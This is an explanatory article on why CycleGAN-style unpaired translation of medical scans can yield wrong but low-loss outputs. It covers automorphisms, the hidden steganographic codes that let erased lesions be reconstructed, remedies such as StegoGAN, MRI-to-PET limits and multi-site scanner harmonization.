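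Some of these automorphisms would be very hard for a network to learn. Swapping two stretches of an interval sends neighbouring points far apart, and a network that computes smooth functions can only approximate such a jump. Moriakov and colleagues therefore looked for smooth automorphisms as well. They assume that a smooth, reversible function generates the images from a list of independent, normally distributed numbers, as in some generative models. Rotating that list leaves its distribution unchanged, so each rotation corresponds to a smooth automorphism of the images.

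Suppose one number in the list controls lesion size and another controls ventricle width. A quarter turn exchanges them. A patient with a large lesion and average ventricles becomes a patient with an average lesion and wide ventricles, but the collection as a whole looks the same.

Shrestha and Fu reach a similar result with weaker assumptions. They show that a continuous, non-trivial automorphism exists if the distribution's density is continuous and positive throughout its domain, and the domain has no holes of a certain kind. Nobody can check these conditions directly for a collection of brain scans, but they are mild enough that a scan distribution with no automorphisms would be surprising.

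The theory also assumes that each source scan has exactly one correct translation, and vice versa. Shrestha and Fu acknowledge that this is often false, since the same content can appear in several styles. For example, an MRI may not determine every value in the matching CT. When the assumption fails, even more translations are consistent with the data.

### What the identity loss changes

The identity loss could in principle separate the correct translation from the others, because it measures how far a scan moves. Proposition 2.3 limits how well it can do so. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}$ be the CycleGAN loss including the identity loss, which has weight $\alpha_{\text{id}}$, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which $\varphi^{-1}$ stretches the distance between two images. Then

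$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G \circ \varphi,\ \varphi^{-1} \circ F) \;\le\; \max(C, 1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G, F) \;+\; 2\,\alpha_{\text{id}}\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert \varphi(x) - x \rVert$$

The left side is the loss of the altered pair. The divergence terms do not change, the cycle term grows by at most a factor of $C$, and the identity term grows by at most the average change that $\varphi$ makes to a scan, counted once for each direction of translation. If the original pair reconstructs every image perfectly, the cycle term stays at zero and only the identity term can rise.

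For a lesion, that rise in the loss is small. Under the map $x \mapsto 30 - x$, the lesion's area in a slice through its centre changes by about 150 mm² on average, which is 0.26% of a 240 by 240 mm slice. If the brightness there changes by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the average change per pixel across the slice is 0.0013. With an identity weight of 10, the loss rises by at most $2 \times 10 \times 0.0013 \approx 0.03$, although the diameters are wrong by 6.4 mm on average.

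When two domains are very different, such as two types of medical scan, the identity loss has a small weight and stays high even for a correct translation. The extra loss that an automorphism adds can then be negligible by comparison, so Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN between substantially different domains in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

The bound is an upper limit on the loss of the altered pair, so it shows that wrong solutions with almost the same loss can exist, but not that training will reach one. The solution a network finds also depends on its architecture, starting weights and the order of the training images. When $C$ is large, the bound may also be too loose to be informative. Only experiments can show whether networks make such errors in practice.

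### Swapped digits and flipped brains

In their first experiment, Moriakov and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as both source and target, so a prevalence mismatch was impossible. The correct translation was to return each digit unchanged. They trained a separate network to recognize digits and compared its labels for the inputs and the outputs.

CycleGAN tended to learn a fixed permutation of the digits, for instance turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2, instead of leaving them unchanged. The researchers suggest that the network had separated a digit's class from its handwriting style, so that any of the 3,628,800 orderings of the ten classes gave an automorphism. This is direct evidence that a network can learn an automorphism that changes content even without a mismatch to cause this.

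The architecture probably made the error easier. The generator had a fully connected layer in the middle, which mixes information from the whole image, and no shortcut connections to carry fine detail from input to output. Most medical translation networks keep the image's spatial layout throughout.

The second experiment used brain scans from BraTS 2015 and networks with shortcut connections that translated between T1 and FLAIR. The researchers flipped the networks' outputs from left to right, hypothesizing that a brain and its mirror image are about equally likely. The networks did not learn this flip themselves. The researchers then checked how much the loss changed and computed the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures agreement with the patient's real target scan in decibels. A drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

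| Identity weight | Loss, normal output | Loss, flipped output | PSNR T1 to FLAIR, normal | PSNR T1 to FLAIR, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, flipping the translated scans left to right raised the loss by only 22%, from 0.83 to 1.01, while the squared error against the real scan grew about sevenfold. A flipped scan shows a tumour in the wrong half of the brain, a serious clinical error that the training objective barely penalised.

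With an identity weight of 10, flipping raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, so the objective now clearly favoured the correct orientation. The PSNR of the normal outputs barely changed, which suggests that the identity loss ruled out the flip without making the translation much more accurate. Flipping is also easy to detect with this loss because it moves pixels all over the head. The lesion map changes only 0.26% of a slice, so the same loss would barely separate it from the correct translation.

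### The argument from simplicity

Unpaired translation works more often than one would expect from an objective that permits so many wrong solutions. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) give the best-known explanation in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. They propose that the intended translation is usually the simplest one that matches the target, and that successful networks are just large enough to learn it. For example, a network that turns handbags into shoes of a similar style could satisfy the objective equally well by turning striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped shoes, but it does not.

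They measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of layers that a network needs to compute it. Composing the correct translation with a reshuffling usually takes extra layers, so a network with only enough layers for the correct translation can't learn the composition. In a toy example, the source is the line segment of points $(x, 0.5)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, and the target is the segment of points $(x, 2)$. Infinitely many maps turn the source distribution into the target distribution, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them, one that keeps $x$ and one that replaces it with $1 - x$.

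The second map is wrong in the same way as the lesion map $x \mapsto 30 - x$. Preferring simple maps rules out the complicated errors but not the mirror image. Galanti and colleagues accept this limitation and connect it to an unpaired network that sometimes translated cars into cars facing the opposite way. On actual scans, changing a lesion's diameter is more complicated than changing one number, because the network has to find the lesion and redraw its surroundings. This supports their argument, but nobody knows how many layers such a change requires.

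They also prove that the number of simplest matching translations is limited by the number of fairly simple automorphisms of either domain. The proof assumes that a network's function determines its weights up to known symmetries, which mathematicians have proved only for certain networks. To check that simple automorphisms are rare, they trained networks to translate an image collection to itself, with an added reward for changing the input. Small networks learned to return the input, larger ones changed only the background colour, and the largest learned other maps that failed the cycle requirement. The digit experiment produced an automorphism without this reward, so this finding does not hold for all data and architectures.

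Their tests on 64 by 64 pixel photographs of faces support the main prediction. They varied the number of layers and measured discrepancy and similarity. Discrepancy is how easily a discriminator can tell the outputs from real target images, so lower is better. Similarity compares the face before and after translation, and a higher value means that more of the person's identity survived.

| Layers | Male to female: discrepancy | Male to female: similarity | Removing glasses: discrepancy | Removing glasses: similarity |
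|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 | 0.323 | 0.470 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 | 0.159 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.071 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

Four-layer networks failed to produce convincing members of the target group. Adding layers made the outputs more convincing but less like the original person. For male-to-female translation, going from six layers to eight halved the discrepancy and cut the similarity from 0.269 to 0.103.

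This supports the claim that extra capacity lets a network depart from the correct translation. It also shows a practical weakness in the remedy, because a developer without paired scans sees only the discrepancy, and choosing the network with the lowest value would mean choosing one that had lost much of the content. The best depth also varied with the task, since glasses removal kept most of its similarity at eight layers but male-to-female translation did not. Galanti and colleagues did not test CycleGAN because its discriminator scores small patches, which could hide the effect of adding layers.

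### Networks that prefer local changes

Another explanation for the success of unpaired translation is that the usual networks work locally. Each layer computes a pixel from its near neighbours, so the easiest way to satisfy the discriminator is to alter the image in place. Richardson and Weiss tested this on photographs of faces in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2020). On a similarity score where 1 means identical, CycleGAN reached 0.914 when colouring grey photographs but only 0.358 when turning upside-down faces the right way up. The turned faces were upright but distorted, and they looked little like the input.

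Richardson and Weiss also trained a network that compressed each image into a list of 512 numbers with no spatial layout, which removes the preference for local changes. This network failed even at colouring, turning a grey photograph into a colour photograph of a different person, although translating back recovered the original. The preference for local changes, not the objective, had kept the right face in the earlier test. *On Unsupervised Image-to-image translation and GAN stability* (2024) likewise attributes CycleGAN's faithful translations to local processing, and *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020), a survey, concludes that training objectives alone can't guarantee a meaningful translation.

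For medical scans, this preference protects against some errors. MRI sequences of the same head share their anatomy, so the correct translation is largely local, and a network that alters pixels in place will tend to leave the skull and ventricles where they are. It is unlikely to flip the image left to right or swap one patient's anatomy for another's.

It protects small lesions much less, because filling an 8 mm lesion with the texture of normal white matter is also a local change and alters few pixels. An experiment by de Bézenac and colleagues illustrates the risk. Every image in their first collection showed a 0 on the left or a 1 on the right, and every image in their second showed a 0 on the right or a 1 on the left. A network can match the second collection by moving each digit to the other side, or by leaving it in place and changing it into the other digit.

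CycleGAN always changed the digit's identity and kept its position. It succeeded on 99.9% of test images when this was the intended task and on none when the task was to move the digit, although 99.9% of its outputs matched the target collection in both cases. The equivalent in a scan would be an image with the anatomy in the right place but the wrong tissue in it.

The reply explains why gross errors are rare and probably accounts for much of CycleGAN's success, but the objective still does not single out the correct translation. The architecture selects one of the many solutions the objective permits, and whether that solution is correct depends on whether the developers' choices happen to suit the task.

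### Why a low loss does not identify the solution

A clinician can't use the training loss to judge a translated scan, because the correct translation and its reshuffled versions can have the same loss. Computing the same loss on new patients doesn't help, because the reshuffling (an automorphism) leaves the distribution of their scans unchanged too. More unpaired training data would give a better estimate of the two distributions, but the ambiguity remains even when both are known exactly.

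Shrestha and colleagues show in a small two-dimensional problem that a network can match the target distribution and still translate points incorrectly. Their network's average translation error was 0.83, on coordinates mostly between −1 and 1. Adding a single correctly paired point to the training reduced the error to 0.17.

Shrestha and Fu (2024) trained two networks to rotate images of handwritten digits by 90 degrees, a task chosen to be hard for networks that prefer local changes. One used the plain CycleGAN loss, and the other also used the digits' labels. As a group, the two networks' outputs were about equally close to real rotated digits, with distances of 16.11 and 16.07. But the plain CycleGAN's outputs were about three times as far from the correct rotated version of each digit, at 0.34 compared with 0.11. Only the second measurement revealed the difference, and it requires the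 correct answer for each image. Labels or a few paired images can make the solution unique under certain conditions, but the loss does not show whether a given network has found it.

Agreement between repeated training runs is also weak evidence that a translation is correct, because runs of one architecture can share a bias and make the same error. In de Bézenac and colleagues' digit experiment, CycleGAN learned the same mapping whichever task the researchers intended.

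A more informative check is to train a second network to disagree with the first. In *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation*, Benaim, Galanti and Wolf (2017) train $G_2$ to match the target distribution while differing as much as possible from the first network, $G_1$. If the correct translation lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some network in the set that $G_2$ is chosen from, the error of $G_1$ is at most the largest possible disagreement between $G_1$ and $G_2$ plus $\varepsilon$. The method also works for a single image. If $G_1$ showed a patient's lesion at 8 mm and $G_2$ could show it at 22 mm while matching the target distribution equally well, the clinician would know that the training data did not determine the lesion's size.

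The guarantee depends on the simplicity hypothesis because it holds only if a small network can learn something close to the correct translation. It also requires the largest possible disagreement between networks. Training may stop before finding it, so a small measured disagreement can be falsely reassuring. A large measured disagreement shows that the answer is ambiguous, but it doesn't identify which network is right.

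The clinician has the source scan and could notice that a lesion measures 8 mm there and 22 mm in the translation, but that comparison works only for features visible in both types of scan. If a synthetic T1 or CT image is made to show something the source scan shows poorly, the clinician can't confirm it from the source, and the only direct check is a real target scan of the same patient.

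## Why does recovering the original scan not prove that the translation is right?

The cycle loss compares a scan with its own reconstruction. A low value means that the second generator could reconstruct the original from the translation, but not that a radiologist could. This matters most when one kind of scan shows more than the other. If the source shows a detail that the target can't, the reconstruction should lack it too, but trained networks often recover such details from a pattern in the translated image that is too faint to see. If the target shows more than the source, the generator has to fill in the extra detail from what was typical of the training patients, and the reconstruction doesn't show whether it did so correctly.

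### How an image can carry an invisible lesion

Patient A's FLAIR slice has a bright inflamed patch beside a ventricle. Suppose the generator $G$ erases it and produces a healthy-looking T1 slice. The discriminator scores this slice as real, since most T1 slices show healthy tissue at that spot. The cycle loss can also stay low, because $G$ can encode the patch in pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice, and the return generator $F$ can use those changes to restore it.

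A lesion can be described in 32 bits, with eight each for its horizontal position, vertical position, diameter and brightness. A slice of 240 by 240 pixels has 57,600 pixels, and each can store one bit if its grey level is made odd or even, which changes it by at most one step in 256. The slice could therefore hold the description 1,800 times over. Real networks learn messier codes than this, but the slice has plenty of room for them.

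Researchers call the effect steganography, after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture. It is a by-product of training, which adjusts $G$ and $F$ together to lower the same loss. If a slight variation in $G$'s output accompanies lesions, $F$'s weights shift to use it and $G$'s shift to strengthen it. Only the discriminator could penalise the pattern. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that training never gives the discriminator a real and a generated image of the same content, which makes a faint pattern hard to detect.

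### Dots on a roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, discovered the effect with about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. A map omits roof colours and trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map. One photograph not used in training showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the reconstructed photograph had every dot in the right place. The same happened with almost every photograph they tried. When they boosted the local contrast of the generated map, fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank.

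They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured the average change in the reconstructions of 50 photographs. The change was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 grey levels out of 256, which a viewer would not notice. Smoother noise, correlated over two pixels or more, had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in fine texture that a person would not see in the map.

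In another test, researchers added a tree to a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a reconstruction with both trees. Adding the same change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended on the surrounding image.

Chu and colleagues also searched for small changes to a map that would make the return generator produce a photograph they had chosen. They could do this from virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The changes they needed shrank as training went on, so training made the return generator more sensitive to faint patterns. The medical equivalent would be a healthy-looking T1 slice from which $F$ could reconstruct a FLAIR slice with almost any lesion.

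A model can reconstruct the original correctly even after a plainly wrong translation. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn video-game street scenes into maps that label each pixel with a category such as road, car or building. It labelled one car as building and tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly. Hidden encoding is more likely when one domain holds more information than the other, but they also found hidden signals in translations between frames of two animated actors, where each frame has exactly one correct counterpart. Adding noise to the translated frames before reconstruction during training cut the mean squared error against the correct frame from 32.5 to 22.2.

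### Erased structures that come back

In *Focus on Content not Noise*, a microscopy study, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) trained CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into fluorescence images, so that the drawings could serve as ready-made outlines for training other software. In a severe example, the generated image showed only one nucleus, yet $F$ recovered the whole drawing from it almost perfectly. They suggest that the discriminator did not penalise the missing nuclei because an image with fewer nuclei looks just as realistic. Similarly, a brain scan without a tumour looks just as realistic as one with a tumour.

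Some researchers erase lesions to create a "pseudo-healthy" version of a patient's scan. *Pseudo-healthy synthesis with pathology disentanglement and adversarial learning* (2020) argues that CycleGAN can then restore the original scan only by hiding information about the lesion in the pseudo-healthy image or storing it in the network's spare capacity. *Adversarial Pseudo Healthy Synthesis Needs Pathology Factorization* (2019) shows cases in which the restored lesion appeared in a different place.

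Even restoring a lesion in the wrong place adds little to the cycle loss. For a 15 mm lesion, this error affects about 0.6% of a 240 by 240 mm slice, counting both the correct and the restored positions. If the brightness there is wrong by 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, the cycle term rises by about 0.03, compared with a total of 0.2 in the worked example for patient A. The cycle loss is therefore poor at preventing errors in small lesions even without a hidden code, and with one it may not rise at all.

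For patient A, the patch would still exist in the file as a numerical pattern, but a radiologist would see normal tissue. If the hospital's software lost some detail when compressing the image, the pattern could disappear too.

### Does removing the hidden signal correct the translation?

Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the translated image before $F$ receives it disrupts the code. Utz and colleagues removed the finest half of the image's spatial frequencies, but only from the copy used to compute the cycle loss. They trained a program on the generated images to outline nuclei and tested it on real ones. Under a strict overlap criterion, its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, rose from 43% to 67%. On a more uniform set of images, it rose from 77% to 86%. Adding random noise instead gave erratic results, with an average of 45% on the first set and a standard deviation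 of 36 points.

Even with the filter, the generated images still differed from the original drawings. The reconstructed drawings now agreed with the generated images, so Utz and colleagues paired each image with its reconstruction and discarded the original drawing. That is a sensible way to make training data, but it would not help patient A, whose translated scan has to match the original.

Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) made a wider comparison of remedies on kidney tissue in *DSA-CycleGAN*. They translated four laboratory stains into a fifth, PAS, and used a program trained on real PAS images to outline glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. Two of the stains show tissue broadly, as PAS does. The other two mark only a few biological features, so the gap in information between them and PAS is larger.

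| Method | F1, similar stains | F1, dissimilar stains |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| Random noise before reconstruction | 0.872 | 0.709 |
| Extra image channel | 0.867 | 0.652 |
| Consistency with a segmentation program | 0.853 | 0.720 |
| DSA-CycleGAN | 0.856 | 0.730 |

Chu and colleagues themselves suggested the extra channel, which gives the network a separate place to store what the target image can't show and so should remove the need to hide it. The channel improved results for similar stains but worsened them for dissimilar ones, and on images from another collection it lowered the score from 0.877 to 0.778. Nisar and colleagues suggest that the network also moved features that should have stayed visible into the channel. DSA-CycleGAN penalises differences between real and translated PAS images in the internal features of a segmentation program. A program of the same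 kind then scores the results, which may explain part of DSA-CycleGAN's lead. No remedy brought results for dissimilar stains close to those for similar ones, and the test slides came from only four patients.

### Domains whose contents do not correspond

Some domains contain categories of object that others lack. Place names appear on maps but not in aerial photographs, and tumours appear in a hospital's collection but not in a collection of healthy volunteers. Such domains are non-bijective, meaning that their contents do not match one to one. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a category that exists only in the target domain unmatchable. Ordinary CycleGAN wrongly adds such a category to translated source images to satisfy the discriminator, and wrongly hides it when translating target images to the source domain.

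Their method turns the second error into a remedy for the first. Suppose the source domain is healthy T1 scans and the target domain is FLAIR scans, some with tumours. StegoGAN splits each generator into an encoder, which converts an image into a grid of features, and a decoder, which converts features into an image. Training begins with a FLAIR scan $y$ of a patient with a tumour. A small network $M$ gives each feature a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that T1 scans contain nothing equivalent:

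$$z = F_{\text{enc}}(y), \qquad z_{\text{un}} = M(z) \odot z, \qquad \tilde{x} = F_{\text{dec}}\big((1 - M(z)) \odot z\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature. The synthetic T1 scan $\tilde{x}$ uses only the matchable features, so it should show no tumour. The return trip adds noise $\epsilon$ to $\tilde{x}$, which destroys any hidden code, and supplies the unmatchable features $z_{\text{un}}$ openly:

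$$y_{\text{rec}} = G_{\text{dec}}\big(G_{\text{enc}}(\tilde{x} + \epsilon) + z_{\text{un}}\big)$$

The network can now restore the tumour without encoding it in the image. In the second half of the step, $G$ translates a healthy T1 scan $x$ twice:

$$y_{\text{gen}} = G_{\text{dec}}\big(G_{\text{enc}}(x) + z_{\text{un}}\big), \qquad y_{\text{clean}} = G_{\text{dec}}\big(G_{\text{enc}}(x)\big)$$

The first version receives the other patient's tumour features, so $G$ can produce the tumours that the discriminator rewards without inventing any. The second version does not receive these features. A further loss makes the two versions match outside the regions that $M$ marked, and a penalty keeps those regions small. After training, only the second, clean version is used.

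Wu and colleagues tested this on real brain scans from BraTS 2018, adapting the experiment of Cohen, Luck and Honari. They trained on 800 healthy T1 slices and 800 FLAIR slices, 480 of which had tumours, and tested on 335 healthy slices. Any tumour in a translated slice was therefore false, and they counted these with a separate tumour detector.

| Method | False tumours per image (%) | False tumour pixels (per 10,000) | Error against the real scan |
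|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.7 | 21.9 | 39.9 |
| SRUNIT, the best rival on false tumours | 21.8 | 15.1 | 42.5 |
| StegoGAN | 4.2 | 1.1 | 36.3 |

By the formula for prevalence mismatch, matching the target collection perfectly would have required adding a tumour to 60% of the healthy slices. The detector found false tumours in far fewer of CycleGAN's translations. This fits the view that a trained network is a compromise between losses, although the detector may also have missed some false tumours. StegoGAN reduced the number of false tumours by about four fifths without using any labels.

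Every test slice was healthy, so the results do not show whether a real tumour would survive translation. The clean generator never translates a T1 scan with a tumour during training, and there is a good chance that it would fail on one, as Kim and colleagues' diffusion model did after training on healthy brains. If both collections contained tumours but in different proportions, as most hospital archives do, the tumour would be neither clearly matchable nor clearly unmatchable. Wu and colleagues concede that this distinction is subjective and that, with enough detail, any two collections could count as unmatchable.

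The result also depends on the weight of the penalty that keeps the marked regions small. The *StegoGAN* appendix varies this weight on aerial photographs and maps, with motorways as the unmatchable category. At a weight of 0.3 the network invented no motorways, but at 0.6 the false-positive rate was 16.8%. At 0.1, the generated maps lost detail and looked far less like real ones. The researchers could choose a good value because they had matched test images. A developer with only unpaired scans can inspect the marked regions, but can't count the false lesions in the same way.

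### What the source scan never recorded

When the target scan shows detail that the source lacks, a hidden signal cannot supply it, but CycleGAN's training can still make the network appear to succeed. To learn MRI-to-PET translation, CycleGAN also translates each PET scan into a synthetic MRI with $F$ and back into a PET with $G$. $F$ can hide the PET detail in the synthetic MRI, which lets $G$ reconstruct the PET accurately. A real patient's MRI contains no such hidden detail, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that $G$ will produce an accurate PET from a real MRI.

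The limit comes from a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. In plain words, processing a measurement can't add information about the thing measured. If $D$ is the patient's condition, $X$ the source scan and $G(X)$ its translation, then

$$I(D; G(X)) \le I(D; X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If two patients have identical MRI scans but different PET scans, the network has no basis for giving each patient the right one. It can only use what it learned from other people.

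*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a paper by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, applies this argument to translation between modalities. Its example is translating PET to CT, where the physics differs so much that the training data can't determine a unique correct mapping. Two lung nodules can take up the same amount of tracer even though only one contains calcium, which CT shows and PET does not. The paper concludes that hallucinations must be expected in such uses and advises against using translation this way.

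Paired training has the same limit. Suppose that among patients whose MRI scans look alike, 70% have a normal uptake of 1.0 in some brain region and 30% have a reduced uptake of 0.6. Even with unlimited matched scans, the best possible output depends on what the training rewards:

| Training rewards | Generated uptake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Small absolute error | 1.0 for everyone | The reduction disappears in all the affected patients |
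| Small squared error | 0.88 for everyone | A mild reduction that no patient has |
| Realistic scans in the right proportions | 0.6 for a random 30%, 1.0 for the rest | Wrong for 42% of patients |

The median, which here is the normal value, gives the smallest absolute error, and the mean gives the smallest squared error. The third row has the most realistic images, but half of its errors show reduced uptake in a patient whose uptake is normal. *Regression is all you need for medical image translation* (2025) similarly argues that medical translation should minimise distortion rather than aim for realism, because invented detail can lead to a wrong diagnosis. An averaged image is safer in that respect, but it can still hide a disease that the MRI doesn't show.

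### Alzheimer's disease in a generated PET scan

Alzheimer's disease lowers the brain's use of glucose, particularly in the temporoparietal region, towards the back and side of the head. FDG PET shows this directly. MRI shows the accompanying shrinkage, but is less sensitive. Generating a PET scan from an MRI would spare patients the cost and radiation of a real one, but the network has to infer glucose use from the brain's anatomy.

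In *DREAM*, a position paper on hallucinations in nuclear medicine, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) cite a realistic generated PET scan with falsely increased uptake in this region, which they warn could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Since the disease lowers uptake, the likely misdiagnosis is a missed case rather than a false alarm. The example also fits awkwardly with their definition of hallucination, which covers added abnormalities but not abnormal regions that the network replaces with normal ones.

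The image comes from *PASTA* (Li, Yakushev and colleagues, 2024), where it shows how an existing diffusion model fails. That model was trained on matched MRI and PET scans from a set of 1,248 pairs, so neither prevalence mismatch nor a lack of pairs explains the error. Li and colleagues compared several methods by their pixel error against the real PET and by how well a classifier trained on each kind of image recognised Alzheimer's disease.

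| Images given to the classifier | Pixel error (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real MRI | – | 79.2 |
| Real MRI with clinical data | – | 81.5 |
| Real PET | – | 87.0 |
| Generated PET, BBDM (diffusion) | 3.88 | 72.9 |
| Generated PET, ResVit (adversarial) | 6.72 | 78.5 |
| Generated PET, PASTA | 3.45 | 83.4 |

BBDM had a much smaller pixel error than ResVit, but its images were less useful for diagnosis than ResVit's images or the MRI scans they were made from. BBDM's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without the disease, varied by 8.5 points between test rounds, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

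PASTA, Li and colleagues' own method, did better than MRI alone. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because a translation can make information easier for a particular classifier or doctor to use without adding any. PASTA also received the patient's age, sex, education, two cognitive test scores and a genetic risk factor, which the MRI did not contain. Its training penalised errors more heavily in regions where Alzheimer's disease is known to reduce uptake. Li and colleagues note that adding clinical data to MRI raised accuracy by only two points, and credit the rest of the gain to the way PASTA combines the two. That remaining gain of 1.9 points is smaller than the variation between test rounds.

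The added data can also mislead a doctor. A poor memory score can help produce a synthetic PET scan with reduced uptake, which the doctor may then take as independent confirmation of the memory test. Li and colleagues also found that signs of disease were fainter in PASTA's images than in real PET, which they expected because the images derive from MRI. Their extended version, *Translating MRI to PET through Conditional Diffusion Models with Enhanced Pathology Awareness* (2026), still describes reproducing disease faithfully as a major challenge.

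## Is translating between scanners safer than translating between modalities?

Translating a T1 scan from one scanner's style to another's, called harmonization, avoids the main obstacle to translating MRI into PET, because both scanners record nearly the same information about the patient. A correct translation changes little, and a radiologist can compare it with the original. Harmonization is therefore safer for features that are easy to see, such as a large tumour, but not clearly safer for subtle signs of disease, which can be as small as the differences between scanners. If the scanners are at sites that see different kinds of patients, removing the differences between sites can also remove part of the disease signal.

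### Why scanners disagree, and why studies pool them

Site effects are differences between scans from different places that are not caused by differences between the patients. In their survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025) trace them to the hardware (manufacturer, field strength, receiver coils), the acquisition (pulse timing, resolution) and the software that reconstructs and filters the image. Copying another hospital's settings does not remove site effects, because manufacturers implement the same sequence differently and users can't adjust most of the details.

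Changing the scan sequence can have large effects on measurements even on a single machine. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*, scanned 39 healthy people with two T1 sequences in one session on one 3-tesla scanner. In the 27 people kept for testing, measured volumes differed between the two sequences by an average of 3.6% for the hippocampus (a structure involved in memory), 8.7% for the ventricles and 31.7% for the white matter of the cerebellum. A disease that shrank the hippocampus by 3% would therefore change its measured volume by about as much as a change of sequence.

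Researchers still pool scans from many sites because one hospital rarely has enough patients to study a rare disease or a small effect. Each site could analyse its own scans and share only the results, but Yang and colleagues note that this makes it hard to model individual patients and that small sites give unstable estimates. Pooling the scans solves both problems but makes the site effects matter more.

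### The easier part

Because the source and target have the same contrast, the correct translation stays close to the input, and developers can penalize change heavily. *IGUANe* (Roca, Kuchcinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the identity loss a weight of 15, three times the weight in the worked example for patient A. Its network computes only a correction, which the software adds to the original scan, so a network that learned nothing would return the scan unchanged.

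These measures protect large structures better than small ones. Ren and colleagues' CycleGAN inverted the contrast of a multiple sclerosis lesion while harmonizing FLAIR scans, so local errors can occur even when translating between scans of the same type. Errors in brain shrinkage, or atrophy, are harder to notice. A radiologist may notice a missing tumour but is unlikely to notice that a hippocampus has become 3% larger.

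### When one site scans mostly patients

Suppose the hippocampus measures 3.5 cm³ on average in healthy people and 3.0 cm³ in patients with some disease. Site A scans 80 patients and 20 healthy people, and site B scans 20 patients and 80 healthy people. Site A's scanner also makes every hippocampus appear 0.2 cm³ smaller than it is.

The average measurement is 2.9 cm³ at site A and 3.4 cm³ at site B. The scanner accounts for 0.2 cm³ of the difference and the mix of patients for 0.3 cm³. A correction that makes the two averages equal adds all 0.5 cm³ to every measurement from site A.

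| Added to site A's measurements | Patients, both sites | Healthy people, both sites | Apparent disease effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.84 cm³ | 3.46 cm³ | 0.62 cm³ |
| 0.5 cm³, the whole site difference | 3.24 cm³ | 3.56 cm³ | 0.32 cm³ |
| 0.2 cm³, the scanner difference | 3.00 cm³ | 3.50 cm³ | 0.50 cm³ |

Without harmonization, the study overestimates the disease effect. The full correction removes 36% of it. Finding the right correction requires knowing the diagnoses, so that researchers can compare patients with patients (2.8 and 3.0 cm³) and healthy people with healthy people (3.3 and 3.5 cm³). Both comparisons give a scanner difference of 0.2 cm³.

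If site A scanned only patients and site B only healthy people, even knowing the diagnoses would not help separate the scanner's effect from the disease's. The averages would be 2.8 and 3.5 cm³, and the 0.7 cm³ gap could come from the scanner, the disease or any mixture of the two. Yang and colleagues call severe confounding of this kind a "fundamental identifiability problem".

Image translation can do more damage than a uniform shift, which keeps the gap of 0.5 between patients and healthy people within each site. If a translation from site A to site B matched site B perfectly, it would make at least 60 of site A's 80 patients (75%) look healthy, according to the formula for prevalence mismatch.

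Real studies are usually less extreme but seldom balanced. Scholten, McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of neuroCombat and Deep Learning Harmonization for Multi-Site Magnetic Resonance Neuroimaging*, studied young people whose mothers drank alcohol during pregnancy, along with unexposed controls. The exposed group accounted for 54% of scans from one Calgary scanner, 31% from its upgraded replacement and 38% from an Edmonton scanner.

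### ComBat adjusts measurements, not images

The most widely used alternative to translation leaves the images alone. ComBat, which statisticians developed for gene-expression data, takes measurements that software has already made from the scans, such as regional volumes or the thickness of the cortex. It models measurement $v$ of person $j$ at site $i$ as

$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + X_{ij}\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}$$

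Here $\alpha_v$ is the overall average, $X_{ij}$ holds the person's known characteristics, such as age and sex, and $\beta_v$ gives their effects. The site shifts the measurement by $\gamma_{iv}$ and scales the remaining variation $\varepsilon_{ijv}$ by $\delta_{iv}$. ComBat estimates these terms, subtracts the average, the effects of the known characteristics and the site shift, and divides what remains by the site scale. It then adds the average and the effects of the known characteristics back. Because a site may have few scans, ComBat stabilizes the site estimates by pooling information across measurements.

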